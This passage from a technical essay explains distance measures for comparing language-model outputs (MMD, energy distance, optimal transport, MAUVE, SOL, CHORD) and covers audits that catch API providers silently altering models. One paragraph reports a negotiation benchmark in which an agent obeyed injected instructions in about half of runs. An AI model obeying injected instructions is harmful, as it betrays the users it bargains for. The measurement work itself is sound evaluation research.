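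An example with the linear kernel shows why. Suppose embeddings are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d directions, each sample has n = 500 texts, and the true centroid shift is 0.3, so that MMD² is 0.09. When the models are identical, the estimate of MMD² varies by chance with a standard deviation of about (2/n)√(2d). In 10 dimensions this is 0.018, so the true value of 0.09 is five standard deviations above zero. In 1,000 dimensions with the same shift, the added dimensions contribute only noise, which raises the standard deviation to 0.179 and leaves 0.09 only half a standard deviation above zero.

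Gretton and colleagues' experiments look more encouraging. With 250 points in each sample, their MMD test beat every alternative at telling apart high-dimensional Gaussians with different means. But they averaged the results over 20 distances between the means, from 0.05 to 50 standard deviations, and half of these were above 1.5, where detection is much easier. On real data, with only 25 samples of 12,600 gene measurements each, the test distinguished healthy from tumour tissue about 99% of the time. The test can therefore detect a large difference in high dimensions, but it can miss the small shifts that a single round of fine-tuning might produce.

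The kernel can be trained to give weight to the directions in which two kinds of text differ. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained a kernel to detect machine-written paragraphs, treating each paragraph as a sample of sentences. On text from ChatGPT, a Gaussian kernel had a power of only 26%, even with an optimised bandwidth. Passing the text's features through a trained neural network before applying the Gaussian raised the power to 92%.

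The standard training objective favors kernels that make machine-written texts similar to one another, which works badly when the texts come from several models with different styles. Zhang, Song and colleagues dropped this part of the objective. With training text from three models and only 1,000 paragraphs, test power rose from 63% to 80% on one such mixture. On text from GPT-J, which was not in the training data, power rose from 32% to 60%, still far below the 93% their method reached on ChatGPT text after training on text from ChatGPT.

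A trained kernel is harder to use than a fixed one for measuring how much a model has changed. The distance has to be measured on texts that were not used to train the kernel, because the kernel may have fit chance differences between its training samples. The distance also depends on which differences the training texts contained. If someone trains a new kernel after each round of fine-tuning, the distance may grow only because the new kernel is better at separating its two samples.

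### Comparing strings directly

MMD doesn't require embeddings, because a kernel can compare two texts directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the model they claim to run. Customers see only the answers, so they can't directly see whether a provider has *quantised* the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), fine-tuned it, or added a watermark, a slight statistical bias in word choice that identifies the text later.

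Their paper compares several kernels. The strictest gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The one that worked best, which they call the Hamming kernel, pads the shorter answer to the maximum length and counts the positions at which the two answers have the same token. Both kernels give answers to different prompts a similarity of 0.

In simulations, each model wrote ten continuations of at most 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia passage openings in five languages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked models. The exact-match kernel detected at most 6% of these changes, because two 50-token continuations are almost never identical.

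A kernel based on edit distance also performed poorly, at 14% to 16% for Llama-3 8B (an open-weight model from Meta), compared with 79% to 100% for the Hamming kernel. This may be due more to how the kernel scaled edit distance than to edit distance itself. The similarity was exp(−edit distance), so two continuations 30 edits apart scored e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. This bandwidth is far too small for texts of this length, and dividing the edit distance by 20 or 30 first might have given a much stronger test.

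The test could also detect light fine-tuning. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate, and after a single pass of 42 steps the test had a power above 50%. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages, so fine-tuning on one task had measurably changed the model's output on an unrelated one.

**The audit.** In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (services at which a customer can query a particular model) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They compared characters rather than tokens, because providers often return only finished text. An endpoint failed if its answers differed from the weights Meta had published, run at both full and half precision. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq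 and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies audited, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.)

Endpoints that failed did not always perform worse. The Fireworks endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of a set of coding problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision reference. Perplexity's endpoint for the same model solved 6%. Across endpoints and quantised versions, MMD² accounted for about 39% of the variation in how far coding accuracy differed.

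Passing the test was also weak evidence that the model was unchanged. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test never detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B in simulation, and it detected the 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time.

**Distances among 13 models.** Maximum mean discrepancy can also measure how much two models differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin estimated the distance between every pair of 13 models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI, using 100 continuations per prompt. Models from the same family were usually close together, whatever their size, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. Exceptions included a preview version of GPT-4 that was far from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the audit, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as Llama-3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

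These figures are values of MMD², which the paper calls MMD, and squared distances don't add like lengths. If model B writes half its answers like A and half like C, the squared distance from A to C is four times that from A to B, rather than twice. Taking square roots gives distances that can be compared as lengths, and turns 0.03 into 0.17.

Later audits have mostly moved away from comparing two samples. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requests one answer from the provider and generates many from a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the provider runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. Sending ordinary prompts only once each makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise an audit and switch to the real model.

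*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examines the probabilities of only one output token, on the reasoning that fine-tuning or quantisation usually changes every weight in the network and so should affect almost any output. *API-TAIL* (2026) fits the temperature and then calculates how probable the provider's answers are under the claimed model, so it needs no reference answers. All three methods require more access than MMD, either to the model's weights or to its token probabilities. They also test whether two models are the same, which is a different problem from measuring the distance between two models known to differ.

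### What strings and embeddings each miss

Embeddings may still be useful despite the success of the Hamming kernel, because quantisation and watermarks change which tokens a model picks, often with little effect on meaning. An encoder trained on paraphrases learns to ignore this kind of difference. For example, a watermark that makes a model write "large" more often than "big" could leave the embeddings almost unchanged while shifting the token counts at each position.

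Sentences with nearly the same meaning can just as easily look dissimilar under the Hamming kernel. "Keep it in the fridge" and "Just keep it in the fridge" have no word in the same position, so they match only in their padding, while any reasonable encoder would place them close together. Padding also makes short answers look similar. Two unrelated answers of 10 tokens, padded to 50, agree at 40 positions. A model that starts giving shorter answers would therefore show a large Hamming distance from its earlier outputs even if its advice stayed the same.

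The Hamming kernel also misses some differences between models, because its features record only how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one model writes "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, and another splits its outputs evenly between "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France". Each word has the same frequency at each position in both models, so MMD is zero, although the first model is always right and the second is always wrong. The exact-match kernel separates them completely because they have no outputs in common.

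Pillutla and colleagues found that embeddings derived from string kernels did not reproduce the expected trends when they compared models' text with human writing. This is compatible with the results on quantised models. Two models can differ measurably in their tokens and still be equally close to human writing, so a string kernel that detects differences in tokens does not necessarily rank models well by their closeness to human writing.

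Word overlap is a cruder string measure with similar problems. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures how much a model's repeated answers vary by the share of distinct words that two answers have in common. The paper calls this a conservative lower bound on the change in behaviour, but acknowledges that harmless paraphrase can inflate the measured variation. It is therefore not a lower bound on changes in meaning. The measured variation can also be too low, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have perfect overlap.

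A string kernel is therefore the better first choice for testing whether anything at all has changed. Studying the content of the changed answers requires an encoder, and in practice calculating both distances takes little effort. A large string distance with a small embedding distance would suggest a change of wording, if both samples were large enough to measure the embedding distance well.

### Energy distance

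The *energy distance* removes the need to choose a bandwidth. It uses ordinary distances in place of similarities:

D = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

An answer from the ±1 model is always 1 away from an answer from the model that always answers 0. Two answers from the ±1 model are 1 apart on average, and two answers from the other model are identical, so D = 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1.

Statisticians developed the energy distance, D, separately from MMD. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) that it is a special case of MMD. With the kernel k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖, the ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ terms in MMD² cancel, leaving D. Like MMD with a Gaussian kernel, D is zero only if the distributions are equal.

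D remains a valid distance if the distances in its formula are raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found that some of these exponents can give more powerful tests than the usual exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, D becomes twice the squared centroid shift, which is zero for the ±1 and 0 models. With the usual exponent, halving every embedding halves D, while a Gaussian MMD with the median rule stays the same because its bandwidth halves too.

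### Optimal transport

*Optimal transport* finds the way to move one sample's embeddings onto the other's that minimizes the average distance moved. For two samples of equal size, this means pairing each text in one with a different text in the other so that the average distance between paired embeddings is as small as possible. That average is the *Wasserstein distance*, W₁. A variant, W₂, minimizes the average squared distance instead and then takes the square root.

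The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the embedding space, so it is easy to interpret. If a tenth of a model's answers move by 0.5 and the rest don't move, W₁ is at most 0.05. W₂ between two Gaussians equals the Fréchet distance, so comparing the two on other distributions shows how much error the Gaussian assumption can introduce. The table gives five distances for the stance models.

| Distance from the ±1 model | To "always 0" | To "mostly 0, sometimes ±2" |
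|---|---|---|
| Centroid shift | 0 | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 0 |
| MMD² (Gaussian kernel, σ = 1) | 0.355 | 0.148 |
| Energy distance | 1 | 0.625 |
| W₁ or W₂ | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the optimal plan moves three quarters of the ±1 answers to 0 and the remaining quarter outwards to ±2, so every answer moves by 1. The Fréchet distance is 0 because these moves don't change the mean or variance.

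Like MMD, W₁ equals the largest difference in averages over a family of functions, here all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. For the first column of the table, the function |t| reaches that maximum. Its average is 1 for the ±1 model and 0 for the other.

This family is so large that it fits the noise in a sample as well as the signal, and in many dimensions the noise can outweigh the signal. Suppose we draw 500 texts from each of two identical models, and their embeddings are Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions with a total variance of 0.6, equal in every direction. Two random texts lie about 1.10 apart, and a text's nearest neighbor in the other sample is about 1.02 away. W₁ between the samples must therefore be at least about 1.02, though the true distance is zero. A true centroid shift of 0.2 would raise that minimum only to about 1.04, but it would raise the centroid shift estimated from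 the same samples from about 0.05 to 0.21. As with the Fréchet distance, the problem is milder for real embeddings.

Noise of this kind could be one reason why some optimal-transport versions of Pillutla and colleagues' score failed to show the expected trends. In the same comparison, the versions built on KL divergence and related divergences all ranked the models identically.

Quantised transport reduces the noise by rounding the embeddings. It groups the embeddings from both samples into clusters, replaces each embedding with the centre of its cluster, and computes the optimal transport distance between the two samples' histograms over the clusters. Suppose three clusters have centres at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the old answers and 40%, 30% and 30% of the new ones. The optimal plan moves 10% of the answers from 0 to 3, so the distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

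After quantisation, two samples from one model differ only by chance variation in a few cluster shares. With 500 texts, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, however many dimensions the embeddings have. But quantisation also hides any movement within a cluster. If the ±1 and 0 answers all fell into the same cluster, the quantised transport distance between the two models would be zero. Smaller clusters would separate them, but with nearly as many clusters as texts, each cluster holds only one or two texts and the original noise returns.

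## MAUVE: comparing histograms of clustered text

Pillutla and colleagues introduced *MAUVE*, a score between 0 and 1, in 2021. It starts from the same kind of histogram as quantised transport but depends only on each cluster's share of the texts, not on where the clusters lie. It compares the shares using KL divergence. In the earlier example, moving the farthest cluster from 3 to 30 would raise the transport distance from 0.3 to 3 but leave MAUVE unchanged.

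### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. The total is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), then KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.193.

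If P sometimes produces an outcome that Q never does, the ratio for that outcome is infinite, and so is KL(P‖Q). Truncated sampling regularly causes this. In the earlier nucleus-sampling example, which dropped a token with probability 0.090, KL(truncated‖full) is only 0.094, but KL(full‖truncated) is infinite. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that truncation tends to improve a model's text, so an infinitely bad score is too harsh. Histograms have the same problem whenever a cluster contains texts from only one of the two samples.

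MAUVE avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with a mixture of both, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture gives positive probability to everything that either distribution produces, so KL(P‖R_λ) is at most −ln λ, which is 0.693 at λ = ½.

When P is human text and Q is model text, the two divergences from the mixture correspond to two kinds of error. KL(Q‖R_λ) is large if the model often writes things that people rarely write, such as the same sentence over and over. KL(P‖R_λ) is large if people often write things that the model rarely or never writes. If P and Q were instead one model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, KL(Q‖R_λ) would reflect what the model writes more often after fine-tuning, and KL(P‖R_λ) what it writes less often.

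### From two samples to one score

The calculation has seven steps:

1. *Embed.* Turn every text into a vector. The original version uses GPT-2 Large's hidden state at the last token.
2. *Cluster.* Put the embeddings from both samples together and run k-means, which places k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats.
3. *Count.* Record how many texts from each sample fall into each cluster.
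4. *Smooth.* Add ½ to every count before converting the counts to shares. Pillutla and colleagues added this step in 2023.
5. *Mix.* Form R_λ from the two histograms for a range of values of λ, typically 25.
6. *Trace the curve.* For each λ, plot the point (exp(−c KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_λ))), where c is a scaling constant.
7. *Take the area.* Add the end points (0, 1) and (1, 0), and calculate the area under the curve.

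The usual settings are 5,000 texts on each side, 500 clusters (a tenth of the number of texts per side), and c = 5. With these settings, smoothing gives an empty cluster a share of 0.5/5,250, or about 0.0001, while a cluster with 10 texts keeps its share of 0.002.

For a small example, take two clusters with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), and leave out the smoothing. At λ = ½ the mixture is (0.65, 0.35), and

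KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.047,

KL(Q‖R) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) = 0.054.

Multiplying by −5 and exponentiating gives the point (0.763, 0.790). Repeating this for other values of λ traces the rest of the curve, and the area under it is about 0.88.

Identical histograms give a curve through (1, 1) and a score of 1. If the two samples have no cluster in common, the score at c = 5 is 1/252, or about 0.004. Scores between these extremes also depend on the scaling constant c. With c = 1, the point in the example would be (0.947, 0.954), so scores computed with different values of c are not comparable.

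### The evidence from GPT-2

The 2021 tests used GPT-2 and Grover, a news-writing model. MAUVE generally scored larger models as closer to human text than smaller ones, and nucleus sampling as closer than sampling without truncation. The curve also showed trade-offs that can't be seen in a single score. For the smallest Grover model, nucleus sampling produced slightly less text that people would be unlikely to write but missed more of what people do write.

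Pillutla and colleagues also collected 3,240 human judgements on eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. People saw pairs of continuations and chose which was more human-like, more interesting or more sensible. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination a score that predicts how often it wins, turned these choices into a ranking for each question. MAUVE's rank correlation with the human-likeness ranking was 0.952, the same as between two rankings of eight that are identical except for two separate pairs of neighbours being swapped.

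The 2023 follow-up used a stricter measure: the lowest correlation that can result from shifting each combination's average MAUVE score either up or down by one standard deviation. This correlation was 0.857. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, obtained the same figure after regenerating the texts and discarding human judgements made in 25 seconds or less, which left 1,698 of the 3,240 judgements.

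The models in these comparisons differ greatly. The largest GPT-2 has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and OpenAI has since replaced it with far better models. A high correlation across such a range is little evidence that MAUVE can rank two versions of one current model.

### How many clusters

As with quantised transport, too few clusters hide differences and too many bring back the noise. Pillutla and colleagues quantified this trade-off for a close relative of MAUVE, the *frontier integral*, which averages the two divergences over λ instead of taking an area:

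FI = 2 ∫₀¹ [λ KL(P‖R_λ) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R_λ)] dλ.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With n texts on each side and k clusters, its expected error is at most about

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first two terms come from estimating k shares from n texts, and the last comes from treating all the texts in a cluster as the same.

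Setting the first term equal to the last gives k³ = n, so k should grow as the cube root of n. For 5,000 texts that is about 17 clusters, far below the default of 500. The three terms add up to 0.12 with 17 clusters and 0.42 with 500. The default sets k to n/10, so √(k/n) stays at 0.32 however many texts one collects.

The bound doesn't prove that 17 is the best choice, because it omits the constants and its last term assumes a well-chosen partition, which k-means may not find. A score can also have a large error and still rank models correctly if the error is similar for all of them. But the instability does occur in practice. When Kornhardt and colleagues varied the number of texts and clusters for one model and one set of human texts, the score with k = n/10 was still changing at 5,000 texts.

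### Clusters or embeddings

Pillutla and colleagues originally credited MAUVE's agreement with human judgement to the curve, because it captures both kinds of error. Pimentel and colleagues disagreed. Nobody can calculate the curve for the full distributions over texts, so MAUVE calculates it for clusters, and they argue that this is too loose to count as an approximation. Every text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the divergence between two distributions over texts splits exactly into two parts:

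KL over texts = KL over clusters + average KL within clusters.

Neither part can be negative, so the KL over clusters is a lower bound on the KL over texts. For example, suppose one cluster holds answers that agree with the user and another holds answers that disagree, and each contains a polite and a blunt answer. A model gives all four answers equally often. After fine-tuning, it still agrees half the time, but 80% of its answers in each cluster are blunt. The KL from the old model to the new one is 0.223 over texts and zero over clusters.

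Pimentel and colleagues then compared several divergences, including MAUVE's area and ordinary KL, with human judgements of quality. All of them agreed better with human judgements when calculated over clusters than over texts, and some of the standard divergences may do better than the area. They concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". They suggest that clusters help by ignoring surface features, since deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from the texts barely changed the scores.

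This comparison can't show whether the clusters or the embeddings account for the improvement, because moving from texts to clusters introduces both at once. The text-level divergences were also at a disadvantage. Most of them require the probability of each text under the distribution of human writing, which is unknown, so Pimentel and colleagues had to estimate it from an evaluation set. They note that such sets typically contain one to ten thousand sentences, too few to train a good language model.

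In 2023 Pillutla and colleagues tested the embeddings and the clustering separately. They kept the embeddings but replaced the clusters with two other ways of estimating the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is enough to estimate a KL divergence. The first uses nearest neighbours. If eight of a text's ten nearest neighbours come from P's sample and two from Q's, the ratio is about 4. The second trains a classifier to tell the samples apart. If it assigns a text to P with probability 0.8, the ratio is again about 4. Both methods found the expected differences in quality and correlated with human judgements, although they were slightly worse than clustering at identifying good sampling settings, whereas the estimates without embeddings described earlier failed.

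The embeddings therefore seem to matter most, and clustering is a convenient way to compare them. The two groups may disagree less than it appears, because Pimentel and colleagues clustered embeddings, and Pillutla and colleagues' rankings stayed the same with other divergences.

### Sliced transport between clouds of tokens

GPT-2 Large's hidden state at the last token mainly reflects the end of a text. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts, MAUVE did not detect the change. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens solves this, but then inserting one stray marker for every ten words pushes MAUVE almost to zero, so it can no longer distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

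The next table gives MAUVE scores computed with the usual last-token embedding. Kornhardt and colleagues took two sets of 5,000 web texts from the same collection, damaged one set in one of two ways, and compared it with the other.

| Words affected | Stray markers inserted | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 2% | 0.901 | 0.967 |
| 5% | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 0.842 |
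| 20% | 0.456 | 0.356 |
| 50% | 0.198 | 0.035 |

Two undamaged sets of text from the same collection get a MAUVE score of 0.970 rather than 1. Shuffling 5% of the words lowers the score by only 0.017, but shuffling 20% lowers it to 0.356.

Their replacement, SOL (sliced optimal transport for language), keeps the hidden states of all the tokens. Each text becomes a cloud of points, and a sample becomes a collection of clouds. Optimal transport between such collections would be very expensive, so SOL reduces each cloud to a single number in three steps:

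1. Project the token vectors onto a random direction, which gives one number per token.
2. Sort these numbers.
3. Multiply them by a random smooth set of weights and average the results.

SOL then sorts the numbers for each sample, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for 1,024 random directions and 1,024 sets of weights, averages again, takes the square root and scales the result for the size of the vectors. Because all the transport takes place on a line, sorting solves the problem exactly. With 5,000 texts in each sample, this part takes about a second on one graphics card.

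The sorted values preserve information that an average loses. If the tokens of one text project to 1, 2 and 3, and those of another all project to 2, both averages are 2. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 applied to the sorted values, the first text becomes (−1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0.67 and the second becomes 0.

In Kornhardt and colleagues' tests, SOL increased steadily with both kinds of damage and varied much less with sample size than MAUVE. It also increased when a sample of news articles lost one of its two topics or gained two new ones. On GPT-2's eight combinations, SOL had a worst-case correlation of 0.881 with human-likeness, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE using the same encoder, a gap equivalent to swapping two neighbours in the ranking. The gap was larger when the encoder was Dream, a newer model with 7 billion parameters (0.952 compared with 0.881).

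SOL can also depend on where in a text a change occurs. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, while the same shuffling in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so an early change affects the hidden states of more tokens than a late one does. MAUVE has the opposite bias. With Dream, which reads in both directions, the two changes raised SOL almost equally, from 2.49 to 4.50 and 4.62. This is one reason Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream.

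SOL is provably zero only when two distributions of texts are identical, provided that the encoder never gives two texts the same last-token vector. This holds for the exact distance, but estimates from samples are above zero even when both samples come from the same distribution: two sets of real web text were 2.07 apart with Dream, compared with 19.0 for the best of the models tested. The paper's bound on the sampling error shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of texts, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts.

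### Models in the wrong order

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, criticise MAUVE for missing incoherence, such as a passage that contradicts itself. They damaged 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, such as reversing cause and effect or mixing in sentences from other documents. As a control, they had a language model paraphrase sentences without changing their meaning. A useful score should change more with the damage than with the paraphrasing. They measured each distance from human text in standard deviations above the average distance between two sets of human texts.

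For MAUVE, they used the frontier integral because the area under the divergence curve flattens out near zero for large differences. With GPT-2 Large's embeddings, contradictions scored 27.6, harmless paraphrases 27.3, and shuffling words within sentences 1.1. The low score for shuffling is hard to reconcile with Kornhardt and colleagues' table, where heavy shuffling brings the MAUVE score close to zero, the end of its scale that indicates a large difference. Kornhardt and colleagues moved words around the whole text, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

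Liu and colleagues' alternative, CHORD, changes both the embedding and the distance. It inserts each text into a prompt that asks Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, for the text's meaning in one word, taking into account the coherence and order of its ideas. The embedding is the hidden state of the model's third-to-last layer at the end of the prompt. CHORD then calculates MMD² with a Gaussian kernel. It sets the kernel's bandwidth on separate human texts and uses the same bandwidth for all comparisons on a given set of texts. CHORD gave contradictions a score of 84.3 and paraphrases 6.0, and it distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase.

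Liu and colleagues tested each of four embeddings with four distances to separate the effects of the two changes. GPT-2's embeddings with MMD detected three of the nine kinds of damage, while the prompted Qwen embeddings detected all nine even with MAUVE's clusters and KL divergence. This supports Pillutla and colleagues' view that the embedding matters most. MMD's main advantage was that it needed fewer texts.

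They also compared six real generators, using ten sets of 500 texts from each. Two were versions of GPT-2, and the other four were diffusion or flow models, which start from noise and refine the whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. Higher MAUVE scores and lower CHORD scores indicate text closer to human text.

| Source of texts | MAUVE | CHORD × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.95 | 0.17 |
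| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 28.4 |
| ELF-L (flow) | 0.09 | 51.2 |
| LangFlow (flow) | 0.65 | 52.6 |
| SEDD (diffusion) | 0.89 | 57.1 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 0.87 | 58.0 |

MAUVE places SEDD and MDLM closest to human writing, ahead of both GPT-2 models. But Liu and colleagues found more abrupt topic changes, repetition and broken transitions in texts from the diffusion and flow models, and a blind human evaluation supported CHORD's ordering. The sets of texts were a tenth of the size that Pillutla and colleagues used. Even so, scores varied by at most 0.05 between sets, which is too little to explain SEDD's lead over GPT-2 Large.

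Text length may matter even more. When Liu and colleagues cut the GPT-2 texts to 256 tokens, the length that the human judges had seen, MAUVE's correlation with human-likeness was −0.21. Kornhardt and colleagues used the same human study but ran MAUVE on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and found a correlation of 0.857. Liu and colleagues attribute their poor result to MAUVE's sensitivity to where the texts end. The two papers' procedures also differ in other ways, but anyone using MAUVE should at least check whether the ranking holds at several lengths. CHORD's correlation was 0.98, and MAUVE reached 0.90 with embeddings from another encoder.

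CHORD's test cases target the property that its prompt asks about, so they favour CHORD over general-purpose scores. The prompt also needs a capable model. With GPT-2 Large, it made the embeddings respond more to paraphrase than to damage on average. A prompt about coherence would also be a poor choice for detecting a model that changed its advice completely but remained coherent. A different prompt may help with such changes. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced a small share of safe chatbot answers with unsafe ones. CHORD detected the change when 5% of the answers were unsafe, and a prompt about safety separated the change more clearly from harmless replacements.

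### Two nearly identical models

Most of these tests compare machine text with human text, where differences are large. Successive versions of one model may differ much less, and MAUVE is least sensitive when its score is close to 1. The two-cluster example shows this. Suppose half of a model's answers are about one subject and half about another, and fine-tuning raises the first subject's share. With no sampling noise, the scores would be:

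| New share of the first subject | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.9999 |
| 60% | 0.998 |
| 80% | 0.88 |

For small changes, MAUVE's drop below 1 grows with the fourth power of the change, so doubling the change makes the drop about 16 times as large. The KL divergences grow with the square of the change. Taking the area under the curve squares this again, because the losses along the two axes almost cancel in the area when both distributions are close to the mixture.

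Sampling noise also lowers the score. For two samples from the same model, chance differences between the histograms give an average KL of about (k − 1)/(4n) from the even mixture. At the usual settings this is 499/20,000 = 0.025, which lowers the area from 1 to about 0.966. Kornhardt and colleagues measured a similar score, 0.970, for undamaged web text. Collecting more texts wouldn't reduce this noise under the usual rule for choosing k, because k grows along with n.

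Now suppose the 500 clusters divide evenly between the two subjects, and the first subject's share rises from 50% to 55%. The expected score falls from about 0.966 to 0.963. But between repeated samples it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so one comparison would probably miss the change. Simply counting the answers on each subject would reveal it easily, since the 5-point difference is five times its standard error of 1 point. MAUVE loses the signal by adding up chance variation from 500 clusters. (These figures assume independent texts and fixed clusters, whereas k-means finds new clusters for every pair of samples.)

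Using 17 clusters would remove most of the noise. If those clusters still separated the two subjects, the same change would be about four standard deviations above the chance level. But the MAUVE score would be about 0.9997, which most papers would round to 1.00. The frontier integral is a better choice here because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change instead of the fourth power.

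## The distance between two samples from the same model

The measured distance between two samples from the same model is rarely zero. In the earlier example with 500 texts on each side, two samples from one model typically had a centroid shift of 0.049, and two undamaged sets of web text had a MAUVE score of 0.970 instead of 1. A centroid shift of 0.06 after fine-tuning therefore means little without a comparison to the *noise floor*, the range of distances that arise when nothing of interest has changed.

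The simplest way to measure this floor is to sample the same model repeatedly. If 20 pairs of samples from the original model have shifts between 0.044 and 0.054, a shift of 0.06 probably reflects a real difference. But the floor applies only to the setup used to measure it, including the number of texts.

### What "nothing has changed" can mean

The right floor depends on the claim, because ruling out chance variation in sampling requires a different comparison from attributing a difference to the training data.

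| What differs between the two samples | What a distance above this floor shows |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws | The models differ on these prompts |
| The prompts, drawn from the same pool | New prompts alone would not explain the distance |
| The serving software, with the same weights | New software alone would not explain the distance |
| The training seed, with the same data | Repeating the training would not explain the distance |

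Using new prompts for the second sample can raise the floor considerably. In the earlier example, where prompts accounted for 0.4 of a total variance of 0.6, two samples of answers to the same 500 prompts were typically 0.028 apart. With new prompts, the distance rises to 0.049. The higher floor is appropriate when the old and new answers come from different prompts, such as users' questions from two months.

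The software that serves a model can change its output even when the weights and sampling seeds stay the same. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the rounding of intermediate results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for their users, reports this problem with vLLM and gives results for three runs. Qwen3.5-9B met the main success criterion in 30%, 30% and 29% of cases, but obeyed injected instructions at rates of 57%, 46% and 47%. A floor measured for one quantity may therefore be far too low for another. The runs also used different seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the software. If the software changed between two training rounds, the easiest solution is to regenerate the earlier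 model's answers on the new version.

### Training the same model twice

A training seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tunes models with three seeds to see how much their cognitive biases vary. It notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, this share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the answers would explain only part of this gap, since its standard error is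 at most about 0.02. Fine-tuning raised the share substantially with every seed, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of seed. But the results at different sampling temperatures overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have reached the wrong conclusion about temperature.

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in their predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two seeds that both give 60% accuracy but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the smallest overlap possible, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right on at least 20% of them.

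The random seed also matters in pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models of 14 to 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed. They measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities on the same human text. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then moved apart as they began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had started, even though each had steadily improved at predicting text. The models' predictions differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words, so the seed may affect what a model writes about more than its grammar.

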